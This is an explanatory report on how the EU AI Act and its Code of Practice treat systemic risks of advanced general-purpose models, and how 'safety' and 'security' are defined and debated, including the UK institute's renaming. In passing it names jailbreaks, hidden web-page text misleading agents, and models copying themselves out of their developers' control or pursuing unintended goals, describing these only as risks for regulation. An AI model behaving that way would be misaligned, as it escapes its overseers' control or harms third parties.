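# Safety risks and security risks of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

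## The EU rules for the most advanced AI models

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Much of the Act regulates AI products according to their use. One chapter regulates the general-purpose models underneath those products and puts extra duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to those models.

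A model might cause such harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, such as by escaping its operators' control. People might also cause it deliberately, by using a model to plan an attack or by stealing the model. People who work on AI often class unintended harm as a "safety" issue and deliberate harm as a "security" issue. The main guide to complying with the extra duties has both words in its title, and how it uses them affects what a company has to test and which protections it has to build.

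### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a customer-service tool may all run on the same model. The Act calls these products "AI systems".

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, gives no numerical threshold, but in practice the Commission looks at how much computation went into training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much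 computation. The figure is only a guide, since a model above it can fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and one below it can still qualify.

Most of a model's parameters are its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples, to change how it behaves. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model rarely becomes a provider itself. In the Commission's interpretation, it does so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A jailbreak is an input, sometimes just a cleverly worded request, meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and it requires no access to the weights.

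Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- inform the companies that build on its model,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence and makes its weights public is exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

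### When a model carries systemic risk

Under the Act's general definition, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore be as great a risk as a likely but modest loss. The definition applies regardless of who causes the harm or whether they intended it.

Systemic risk is a much narrower concept. Article 3(65) limits it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, any of five interests: safety, public security, public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Finally, the impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is,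 from the model into the products that contain it and on to the people who use them.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter this category. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, if it decides that the model is equivalent in capabilities or impact. The criteria the Commission lists include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and the model's access to tools.

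A provider can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the time the model crosses the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider.

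The capabilities of the most advanced models change over time, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. The experts who drafted the guide to these duties raised this problem in July 2025, in the statement that opens the *Safety & Security Chapter* on artificialintelligenceact.eu (a website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit). They explained that they had written for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, set up a fast way to contest the presumption, or look at measures other than computation. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when the state of the art makes this necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act, still has 10^25.

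### The four duties and the timetable

Once a model is in the category, its provider has four further duties under Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page gives in full:

- (a) **Evaluate the model**, using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave, and the provider must document it.
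- (b) **Assess and mitigate systemic risks** at EU level, including their sources. The duty covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it.
- (c) **Report serious incidents**, meaning events that cause grave harm, to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
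- (d) **Ensure adequate cybersecurity** for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), this grace period was meant to give providers time to work with the AI Office.

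The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A provider can be fined solely for refusing an information request. These powers apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

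The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the start date for enforcement against model providers unchanged. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

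### The Code of Practice

The four duties are short and leave many details open. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without making clear what that involves in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts (13, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025)) wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs and published the code on 10 July 2025.

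The document has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for providers of all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, covers only models with systemic risk and corresponds to the four duties of Article 55(1). This chapter is called "the Code" below.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that signs can point to its adherence. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and persuade the Commission that they are good enough. The European Commission (2025) announced that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code, and promised them more predictability and less paperwork. The AI Office also committed to treating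 signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith during the first year. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Under Article 55(2), complying with European harmonised standards gives providers a "presumption of conformity". These are technical standards that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Signing the Code does not give providers this presumption, although CSET's article says the Code carries one. Until a relevant standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, but the law does not presume that they do.

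Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The large Chinese developers are also missing from the list. The legal duties apply to any provider whose model falls in the category, whether or not the provider signed the Code.

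The Code sets out these duties as a cycle that a provider must complete at least once before placing a model on the market. The provider first identifies the systemic risks, which for every model must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider then analyses each risk. It tests what the model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities) and what its setting allows it to do (its affordances), and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be as rough as "unlikely" and "high" on a grid, or as exact as a percentage and a sum in euros. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it is not, the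 provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protective measures and repeat the cycle from the beginning. It reports the process and results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it normally updates at least every six months for its most capable models. Between full cycles, the provider continues monitoring and runs lighter tests.

Providers set the level of risk that they find acceptable. The Code requires them to describe and justify their criteria in a written framework, which partly offsets what looks like a serious weakness. CSET interprets this to mean that a company cannot simply relax criteria it fixed in advance when a release date approaches. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, so it can at least compare the provider's decision with the criteria. The public sees much less, because providers only have to publish summaries, and only where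 publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

When a provider has to add protective measures, the Code distinguishes "safety mitigations" (Commitment 5) from "security mitigations" (Commitment 6). The requirements differ, so a provider needs to know which kind a measure is. The Code's glossary doesn't define "safety" or "security", although both words are in the chapter's title and the glossary has entries for "appropriate", "including", "best practice" and "insider threats". This leaves open what makes a risk, or a measure against it, a matter of safety rather than security.

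## Competing definitions of AI safety and AI security

Researchers, lawyers and governments distinguish "safety" from "security" in at least three ways. Some distinguish them by intent, using "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate harm. Others distinguish them by what needs protection, using "safety" for protecting people from the AI system and "security" for protecting the system from people. A third usage makes "safety" the name of the whole field, including deliberate harm. Accidents and thefts are mostly classified the same way under all three, but misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, is not. Much of what the Code requires providers to assess involves misuse.

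### Definition by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff of Ohio State University give the most formal definitions in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". In the presence of adversaries, a secure system keeps its secrets (confidentiality), prevents unauthorised changes (integrity) and works when authorised users need it (availability).

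Their example is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the rule to the message he receives and compares the result with the checksum. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits. An order to pay 250 then has the checksum 7. If noise turns the 250 into 950, Bob computes 14 instead of 7 and knows that something went wrong.

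A forger can easily defeat the checksum. Eve intercepts the order, changes 250 to 950, changes the checksum to 14 and sends both on, and Bob notices nothing wrong. To stop her, Alice replaces the checksum with a message authentication code, which depends on the message and on a secret key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the amount, but she cannot produce the matching code without the key. The damage to the message is the same whether noise or Eve causes it, but the remedies differ. The checksum can detect noise but not Eve's forgery, while the authentication code can detect both.

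Lin and colleagues apply the same test to misuse, which they define more broadly than most people do. They classify it as misuse in a safety context when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on it. They classify it as a security matter when an attacker tricks the chatbot into bypassing its filters and writing malicious code. Only human intent counts in this test. A model that pursues goals its developers never wanted is a safety problem, however purposeful its behaviour looks, because no person intended harm.

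Some harms fit neither of the two formal definitions. Someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and gets them intends harm, so the outcome is not "unintended". But this person has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations either, because they used the chatbot as any customer would. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues count "deliberate misuse" as a security threat, yet they also list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" among a chatbot's safety tasks, and content filters among the safety mechanisms. Intent alone therefore does not determine how they classify such a case.

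### Definition by what is protected

*For Policy's Sake*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European corporation, defines the terms more simply. Safety means protecting humans from AI, and security means protecting AI from malicious humans. Safety covers people's well-being, their rights and the environment, while security covers the system, its data and intellectual property such as model weights. The lawyer wrote the post after finding that regulators often treat the two as one, and reported that many policymakers took alignment (making a model's goals match human intentions) for "some sort of security ideal".

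Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They write that safety typically means preventing harm that a system might inflict on the world around it, and security means protecting the system itself. They treat the presence of an attacker as a separate question, which helps to explain why the definitions diverge. Whether a case is classified by what is harmed or by whether there is an attacker, the result is usually the same. For example, bad advice to an honest user is unintended harm to a person, while theft of a model's weights is a deliberate attack on the system. The two classifications differ when someone uses a working model against other people, because the harm is deliberate but the system is unharmed. They also differ when an employee leaks the weights by mistake, because the system needed protection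 but there was no attacker.

In 2024, the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* used a similar division to limit its scope. It proposed a voluntary code of practice on cyber risks *to* AI, and excluded both safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". A hacker who breaks into an AI developer poses a risk to AI, whereas the risk stems from AI if the same hacker uses a model to break into a hospital. Both are deliberate cyber-attacks, so the attacker's intent does not distinguish them. Although the consultation excluded safety, the government described cyber security as "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems".

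The lawyer's own examples fit the simple rule less neatly. *For Policy's Sake* classifies jailbreaks as a security problem, although the people who need protection from a jailbroken chatbot are often third parties. It also classifies agents that copy themselves out of their developer's control as a security problem. This makes sense if the distinction depends on what needs protection, because the developer wants to keep the model where it is. But if the distinction depends on intent, the same event would be a safety failure when no malicious human is involved.

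### Safety as an umbrella term

The broadest definition of AI safety has the most official backing. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review, after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and some 30 countries nominated its advisory panel. The report defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Its examples were giving users dangerous information, costly malfunctions and "being used for nefarious purposes".

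The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a safe system as "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This is a more realistic standard, since it requires harm to be unlikely, whereas the previous edition required systems to avoid it. The definition also no longer depends on "outputs", an awkward word for AI agents, which can cause harm through their actions as well as their answers.

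Both editions define security narrowly, as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Bengio and colleagues include a model's resistance to malicious users in robustness, which they define as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. Under these definitions, withstanding jailbreaks makes a model safer but not necessarily more secure.

The scope of the International AI Safety Report changed between editions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) summarises the 2025 edition as covering malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", with the last group including environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition kept the three groups but left out those subjects, along with bias, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It uses "systemic risk" to mean risks from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations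 and society, such as effects on jobs, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Bengio and colleagues warn in their glossary that the AI Act defines the term differently.

Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "safety" to the field's early years. In the mid-2000s, people who worried about a future superintelligence used the word to mean protecting humanity from it, and human attackers were not their main concern. As models became products and the list of dangers grew, some researchers kept using "safety" to cover all of them. Lin and colleagues accept that this can be useful in public debate and high-level policy, but object to it when someone has to choose a specific protective measure.

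### Four test cases

The sources classify only some of the cases below themselves. The other entries follow from their definitions.

| Case | By intent | By what is protected | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives an honest user wrong medical advice | Safety: nobody intends harm | Safety: the user needs protection | Safety: a malfunction |
| A user asks for help with making a dangerous pathogen | Security: the user intends harm | Safety: potential victims need protection. Security as well if the user attacks the safeguards | Safety: malicious use |
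| Someone steals a model's weights | Security: the theft is deliberate | Security: the model needs protection | Security, with consequences for safety because the thief may misuse the model |
| Hidden text on a web page misleads an AI agent | Security: someone planted the text on purpose | Security for the attack, safety for any harm to people | Security for the interference, safety for any harm it causes |

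The medical case is easy to classify, and so is the theft, except for what the thief does next. The three usages disagree only mildly about the misled agent. They all treat the hidden text as an attack on the system, but they differ on whether the resulting harm also counts as a safety risk.

Whether a model that explains how to make a pathogen poses a safety risk or a security risk depends on how the terms are defined. A company that takes "security" to mean protecting its model's weights could meet every security requirement and still sell such a model. If it also takes "safety" to mean preventing accidents, it might never test the model against people determined to misuse it. Qi and colleagues saw a similar gap in early red-teaming of language models, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The testers seldom used the kinds of attack that security researchers consider routine.

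Qi and colleagues argue that preventing misuse takes both safety and security work. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a pathogen, and this safety measure may be enough when the user asks plainly. A determined user will respond to the refusal with a jailbreak. The developer then has to defend the refusal itself against attack, which is a security problem. One user's attempts to get the same help can therefore raise both safety and security problems in a single conversation.

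The distinction between safety and security explains an old dispute about jailbreaks. Critics used to say that jailbreaks hardly mattered, because a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb were naive and impractical. They were judging jailbreaks by the harm that followed. From a security standpoint, any bypass of a safeguard is a failure, whatever the model then produces. Qi and colleagues thought that studying such failures on weak models would prepare developers for stronger ones. In 2025, several companies released new, stronger models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

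Intent is also hard to observe. A virologist and a terrorist may type the same question, and the provider sees only the question. Some people attack a chatbot's safeguards out of curiosity or for fun. Qi and colleagues give the example of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved in 2016 after users fed it provocative messages. A provider has to choose its protective measures before it knows who will use the model, and a filter that blocks an answer blocks it for everyone. The Code likewise classes refusals and filters as safety mitigations, whoever the user is and whatever their motive.

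### The UK's AI Safety Institute changes its name

In the UK, the choice between "safety" and "security" raised the question of what a public body should work on. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

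*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the renaming, attributed the new name to the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". These included chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

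The dangers on that list are harms people might do to others with the help of AI. If the terms are defined by what needs protection, the institute works mainly on safety. Its new name fits only if security concerns deliberate harm, or means national security, which is a different idea. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* found later that month that experts agree that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacks, data breaches and tampering. Kyle's own department had used the word in much the same way. Its call for views, updated two weeks before the Munich speech, excluded cyber-attacks carried out using AI, but the renamed institute made these attacks a priority.

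Critics worried mainly about what the agency would stop covering. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

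Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) answered in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that his department handles bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. This responds to the charge of abandoning the subject, but Kyle did not say that either effort would test the most advanced models for bias. He also wrote that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on the same day as the statement, Kyle (2025) gave a different reason, that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations".

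Other critics feared that the institute would neglect accidents. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that every harm on the new list has a clear perpetrator. It argued that looking only at misuse is like ignoring an aeroplane's safety "and only worrying about who the pilot is". Kyle addressed this concern in his statement. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The institute later helped run the secretariat for the report's 2026 edition, which has a chapter on loss of control, and this supports him to some extent. The Center for AI Policy cared little about the name, so long as such a body covers both misuse and technical failures.

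In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, noted the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. She warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear models for military use before they are ready, and wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. Kyle argued that the government can run informed tests because it works with the companies. He also told the UK institute to test models wherever they come from. These points address access and coverage but hardly address independence, since the press release that announced the institute's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic.

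Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presented the change as part of a wider retreat. The UK and the US had both just refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and in June 2025 the US also renamed its AI Safety Institute. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted the new names would matter much because he considered earlier policy "largely ineffective anyway".

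### Reasons to separate the two

Accidents and attacks call for different methods. Much safety work tries to lower a model's average failure rate, for example by collecting requests that the model should refuse and training it on them. This average is misleading when someone is attacking the model. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who has found a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million times. Security researchers therefore judge a defence by its worst case, and often reject it after a single successful attack.

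Either approach can mislead people who apply it to the wrong problem. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, work reasonably well while nobody is trying to remove them, but an attacker can reword a text until the mark is gone. Qi and colleagues say that policymakers confuse these situations when they write rules suited to honest use and expect those rules to stop attackers too. The opposite mistake is to reject a cheap measure because a determined attacker could get around it, even though it prevents many accidents.

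General safety rules have also left out attackers in the past. American makers of medical devices already had to manage risks under a safety regulation, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues saw signs of a similar blind spot in AI. They searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five concerning attacks on AI. The medical-device case is stronger evidence than this word count, which is only a weak indication of what a company does.

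The two fields also need different specialists and different rules about secrecy. In aviation, one group enforces standards for aircraft and operating procedures, and another screens passengers and reinforces cockpit doors. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example from face recognition. A camera may fail to recognise people with certain features as human, and investigators can discuss that failure openly. But people may also deliberately alter their features to get past a home security camera. Investigators then need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it and which other products share the weakness. If few attackers know the trick, publishing the details before a fix is ready would help more of them use it.

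The argument from accountability is more ambiguous. *For Policy's Sake* finds the distinction useful for policy teams that have to decide who is responsible for what. The distinction may also affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues suggest that, under US law, a company that built no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes. If it followed best practice and users broke through the safeguards, a court might find that the company did not cause the harm. The law is unsettled, but if courts took this view, companies would have a reason to describe their failures as attacks.

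### Reasons to keep them together

One objection to distinguishing AI safety from AI security is that people disagree about how to do it, so the distinction only adds to the confusion. Qi and colleagues document this disagreement. In 2016, Amodei and others treated safety mainly as the prevention of accidents and security as a related field. In 2021, Hendrycks and others placed many security problems inside safety, and in 2023 Thacker, writing from the security side, placed safety inside security. This confusion could lead to laws that overlook attackers, if academics call for "AI safety" rules with attackers in mind but officials understand the term narrowly.

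Qi and colleagues want regulators to state both objectives explicitly, whatever they call them, rather than drop the distinction. Nuclear diplomacy supports their view. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security, but American negotiators still had to separate the two subjects. The US could share techniques for preventing accidents fairly freely, whereas sharing its methods for stopping intruders might have exposed its own weak points.

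A second objection is that safety and security problems are too entangled to separate. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car can cause a crash, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. An emergency shutdown mechanism is a safety device, but it offers little protection if an intruder can disable it. Lin and colleagues accept this but still want two disciplines within one system of risk management. They suggest using the same red-teaming exercise to look for accidental failures and openings for attackers, and monitoring for both malfunctions and intrusions. This seems largely right, because the distinction helps people who test whether a shutdown mechanism works to see that they must also check whether an intruder could disable it.

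Separate names may also lead to separate departments that do not talk to each other. *For Policy's Sake* anticipates this criticism and replies that the categories are only an aid to communication and that engineers should correct them. That intention alone is unlikely to prevent organisational silos. Nuclear energy has long had separate safety and security communities, and according to Qi and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency recently suggested that they would benefit from working together more. Sestito made a related point to Axios, warning against neatly classifying each problem as either bias or content.

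The better reply is to keep the specialists but coordinate their work, reducing the risk that both miss a case. Lin and colleagues recommend mixed teams of developers, safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, lawyers and social scientists. *When it comes to AI incidents* proposes a common reporting form for all AI incidents, with extra fields for attacks. It also calls for a clear way to pass a case from safety staff to security staff, since an apparent accident may reveal a weakness that someone could exploit.

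Separate safety and security teams face the hardest decisions when a gain for one is a loss for the other. An authentication code protects against both noise and forgery, but some defenses for AI models involve a trade-off. In adversarial training, for example, developers train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to withstand them, which can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A security team working alone might accept too large a loss of accuracy, and a safety team might refuse any. Someone with authority over both has to decide, and that person needs separate measurements of ordinary performance and of performance under attack.

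The AI Office appears to favour merging safety and security, at least for high-risk AI systems. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a 2025 slide presentation by Jugel, a legal and policy officer at the Office, describes the Act as "a unified approach to safety and security". Jugel tells organisations to treat cybersecurity as an integral part of developing an AI system and "not a separate domain", and writes that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is "by definition, not safe". This is close to the umbrella usage, and legally it means that good behaviour cannot make up for poor security. Jugel's statement about safety concerns high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, and does not automatically extend to general-purpose models. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) lists cybersecurity as a separate duty.

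## What the AI Act means by safety, public security, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 55(1) makes cybersecurity a separate duty, but the AI Act doesn't define the word. Article 3, which has contained 70 definitions since the 2026 amendments, doesn't define "safety", "public security" or "robustness" either. Readers have to work out what these terms mean from the articles that use them, from other EU laws and from the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that recitals are not strictly binding, but that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great authority.

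### Safety and public security as interests

Article 3(65) lists "safety" and "public security" among the things that a systemic risk can harm, along with public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The list doesn't mention causes. Suppose an extremist uses a model to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply, while in another city the waterworks uses a model to control its pumps and the model adds too much chlorine. Both events harm public health and safety, and both might harm public security. The definition treats them alike, so a provider cannot ignore either event on the basis of whether someone intended the harm.

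Elsewhere in the Act, "safety" usually means what it does in product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A feature that only makes the product more convenient does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. These rules don't apply to general-purpose models, but they show what EU lawmakers usually mean by safety. This meaning is close to the definition by what is protected, because it concerns harm to people and property.

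The term "public security" predates the AI Act in EU law and has little to do with protecting a model from theft. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) takes a definition from the EU's regulation on the free flow of non-personal data. Under that definition, public security is at stake only when a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" endangers a fundamental interest of society. Examples include dangers to public institutions, essential services or the survival of the population. The definition does not require an attacker, so a model that malfunctioned and cut off electricity to several countries could harm public security.

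National security is a separate concept, and EU law leaves it to the member states. The Court of Justice defined it in a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, as the interest in protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, for example against terrorism. This definition overlaps heavily with public security. As Vogiatzoglou interprets the judgment, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. She doubts that anyone can distinguish the two kinds of threat before an AI system goes on the market.

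The line matters because Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems that companies sell, or that anyone uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not the kind of threat. A provider therefore cannot omit the risk that terrorists will use its public chatbot to develop a biological weapon, even though terrorism threatens national security. If the police also use a system built for an intelligence agency, the Act applies to it. Vogiatzoglou concludes that suppliers serving both markets may have to develop two versions.

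She also argues that the exclusion may conflict with the Court's case law. The 2020 judgment limited the national security exception to purely governmental activities, but Article 2(3) applies whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. The Court could therefore narrow the exclusion if a case reaches it.

### Misuse and loss of control in the recitals

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page contains the Act's fullest list of systemic risks. According to the recital, international approaches have so far identified a need to watch for "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is the closest the Act comes to the definition by intent for general-purpose models, and it puts intentional misuse and unintended control issues in the same legal category.

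The word "intentional" is needed because the Act also uses "misuse" more broadly. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system as any use outside its intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A nurse who uses an office chatbot to calculate a dose could be misusing it in this sense without meaning any harm.

The recital also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, harmful bias and disinformation. The list includes models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Several of these could happen deliberately or by accident. For example, a model might copy itself because an attacker instructed it to or because it was pursuing a goal its developers never wanted, and the recital does not specify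 a cause.

A different part of recital 110 lists "model security" among the factors that influence how large a systemic risk is, along with misuse, the model's reliability, its autonomy, its access to tools and the possibility of removing its guardrails. Poor security is thus a source of systemic risk, since a thief who copies the weights can use the model to harm other people. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources", so weak protection of the weights belongs in the risk assessment as well as under the cybersecurity duty in point (d).

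The European Commission's *Recital 114* page gives the extra duties two separate aims: to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The same evaluations serve both aims, so the Act does not require two sets of tests. These evaluations include adversarial testing by the provider's own staff or by independent outsiders, and lawmakers wanted them done especially before a model's first release.

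### The scope of the cybersecurity duty

Article 55(1)(d) doesn't list the threats a provider has to protect its model against, but the European Commission's *Recital 115* page does. Providers should consider cyberattacks, unauthorised access, theft, "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases" and "circumvention of safety measures".

If the Court follows the recital, the cybersecurity duty covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate attacks. An employee might, for example, copy the weights to a public server by mistake. Intent still matters, because the recital introduces the whole list as concerning systemic risks "associated with malicious use or attacks". The danger of an accidental leak is that strangers might download the weights and misuse them.

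"Circumvention of safety measures" in recital 115 is a good description of a jailbreak, although the recital doesn't use that word. The 2026 amendments make this reading more plausible. They prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a provider has broken the law if its system could foreseeably produce such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council give examples in a recital, including training a model to refuse, filtering content and detecting abuse, and they expect providers to anticipate that people will circumvent these measures. EU lawmakers thus use "safety measures" for protections against people who intend harm. The prohibition is a later rule about AI systems, so it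 cannot settle what the phrase means in recital 115.

Nolte and colleagues likewise equate the circumvention of safety measures with jailbreaking, and they consider jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. They also propose treating a weakness as specific to AI if replacing the model with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules would remove it. Jailbreaks would no longer be a problem after such a replacement, although a stolen administrator password still would be. They infer that the "cyberattacks" in recital 115 include attacks on AI-specific weaknesses.

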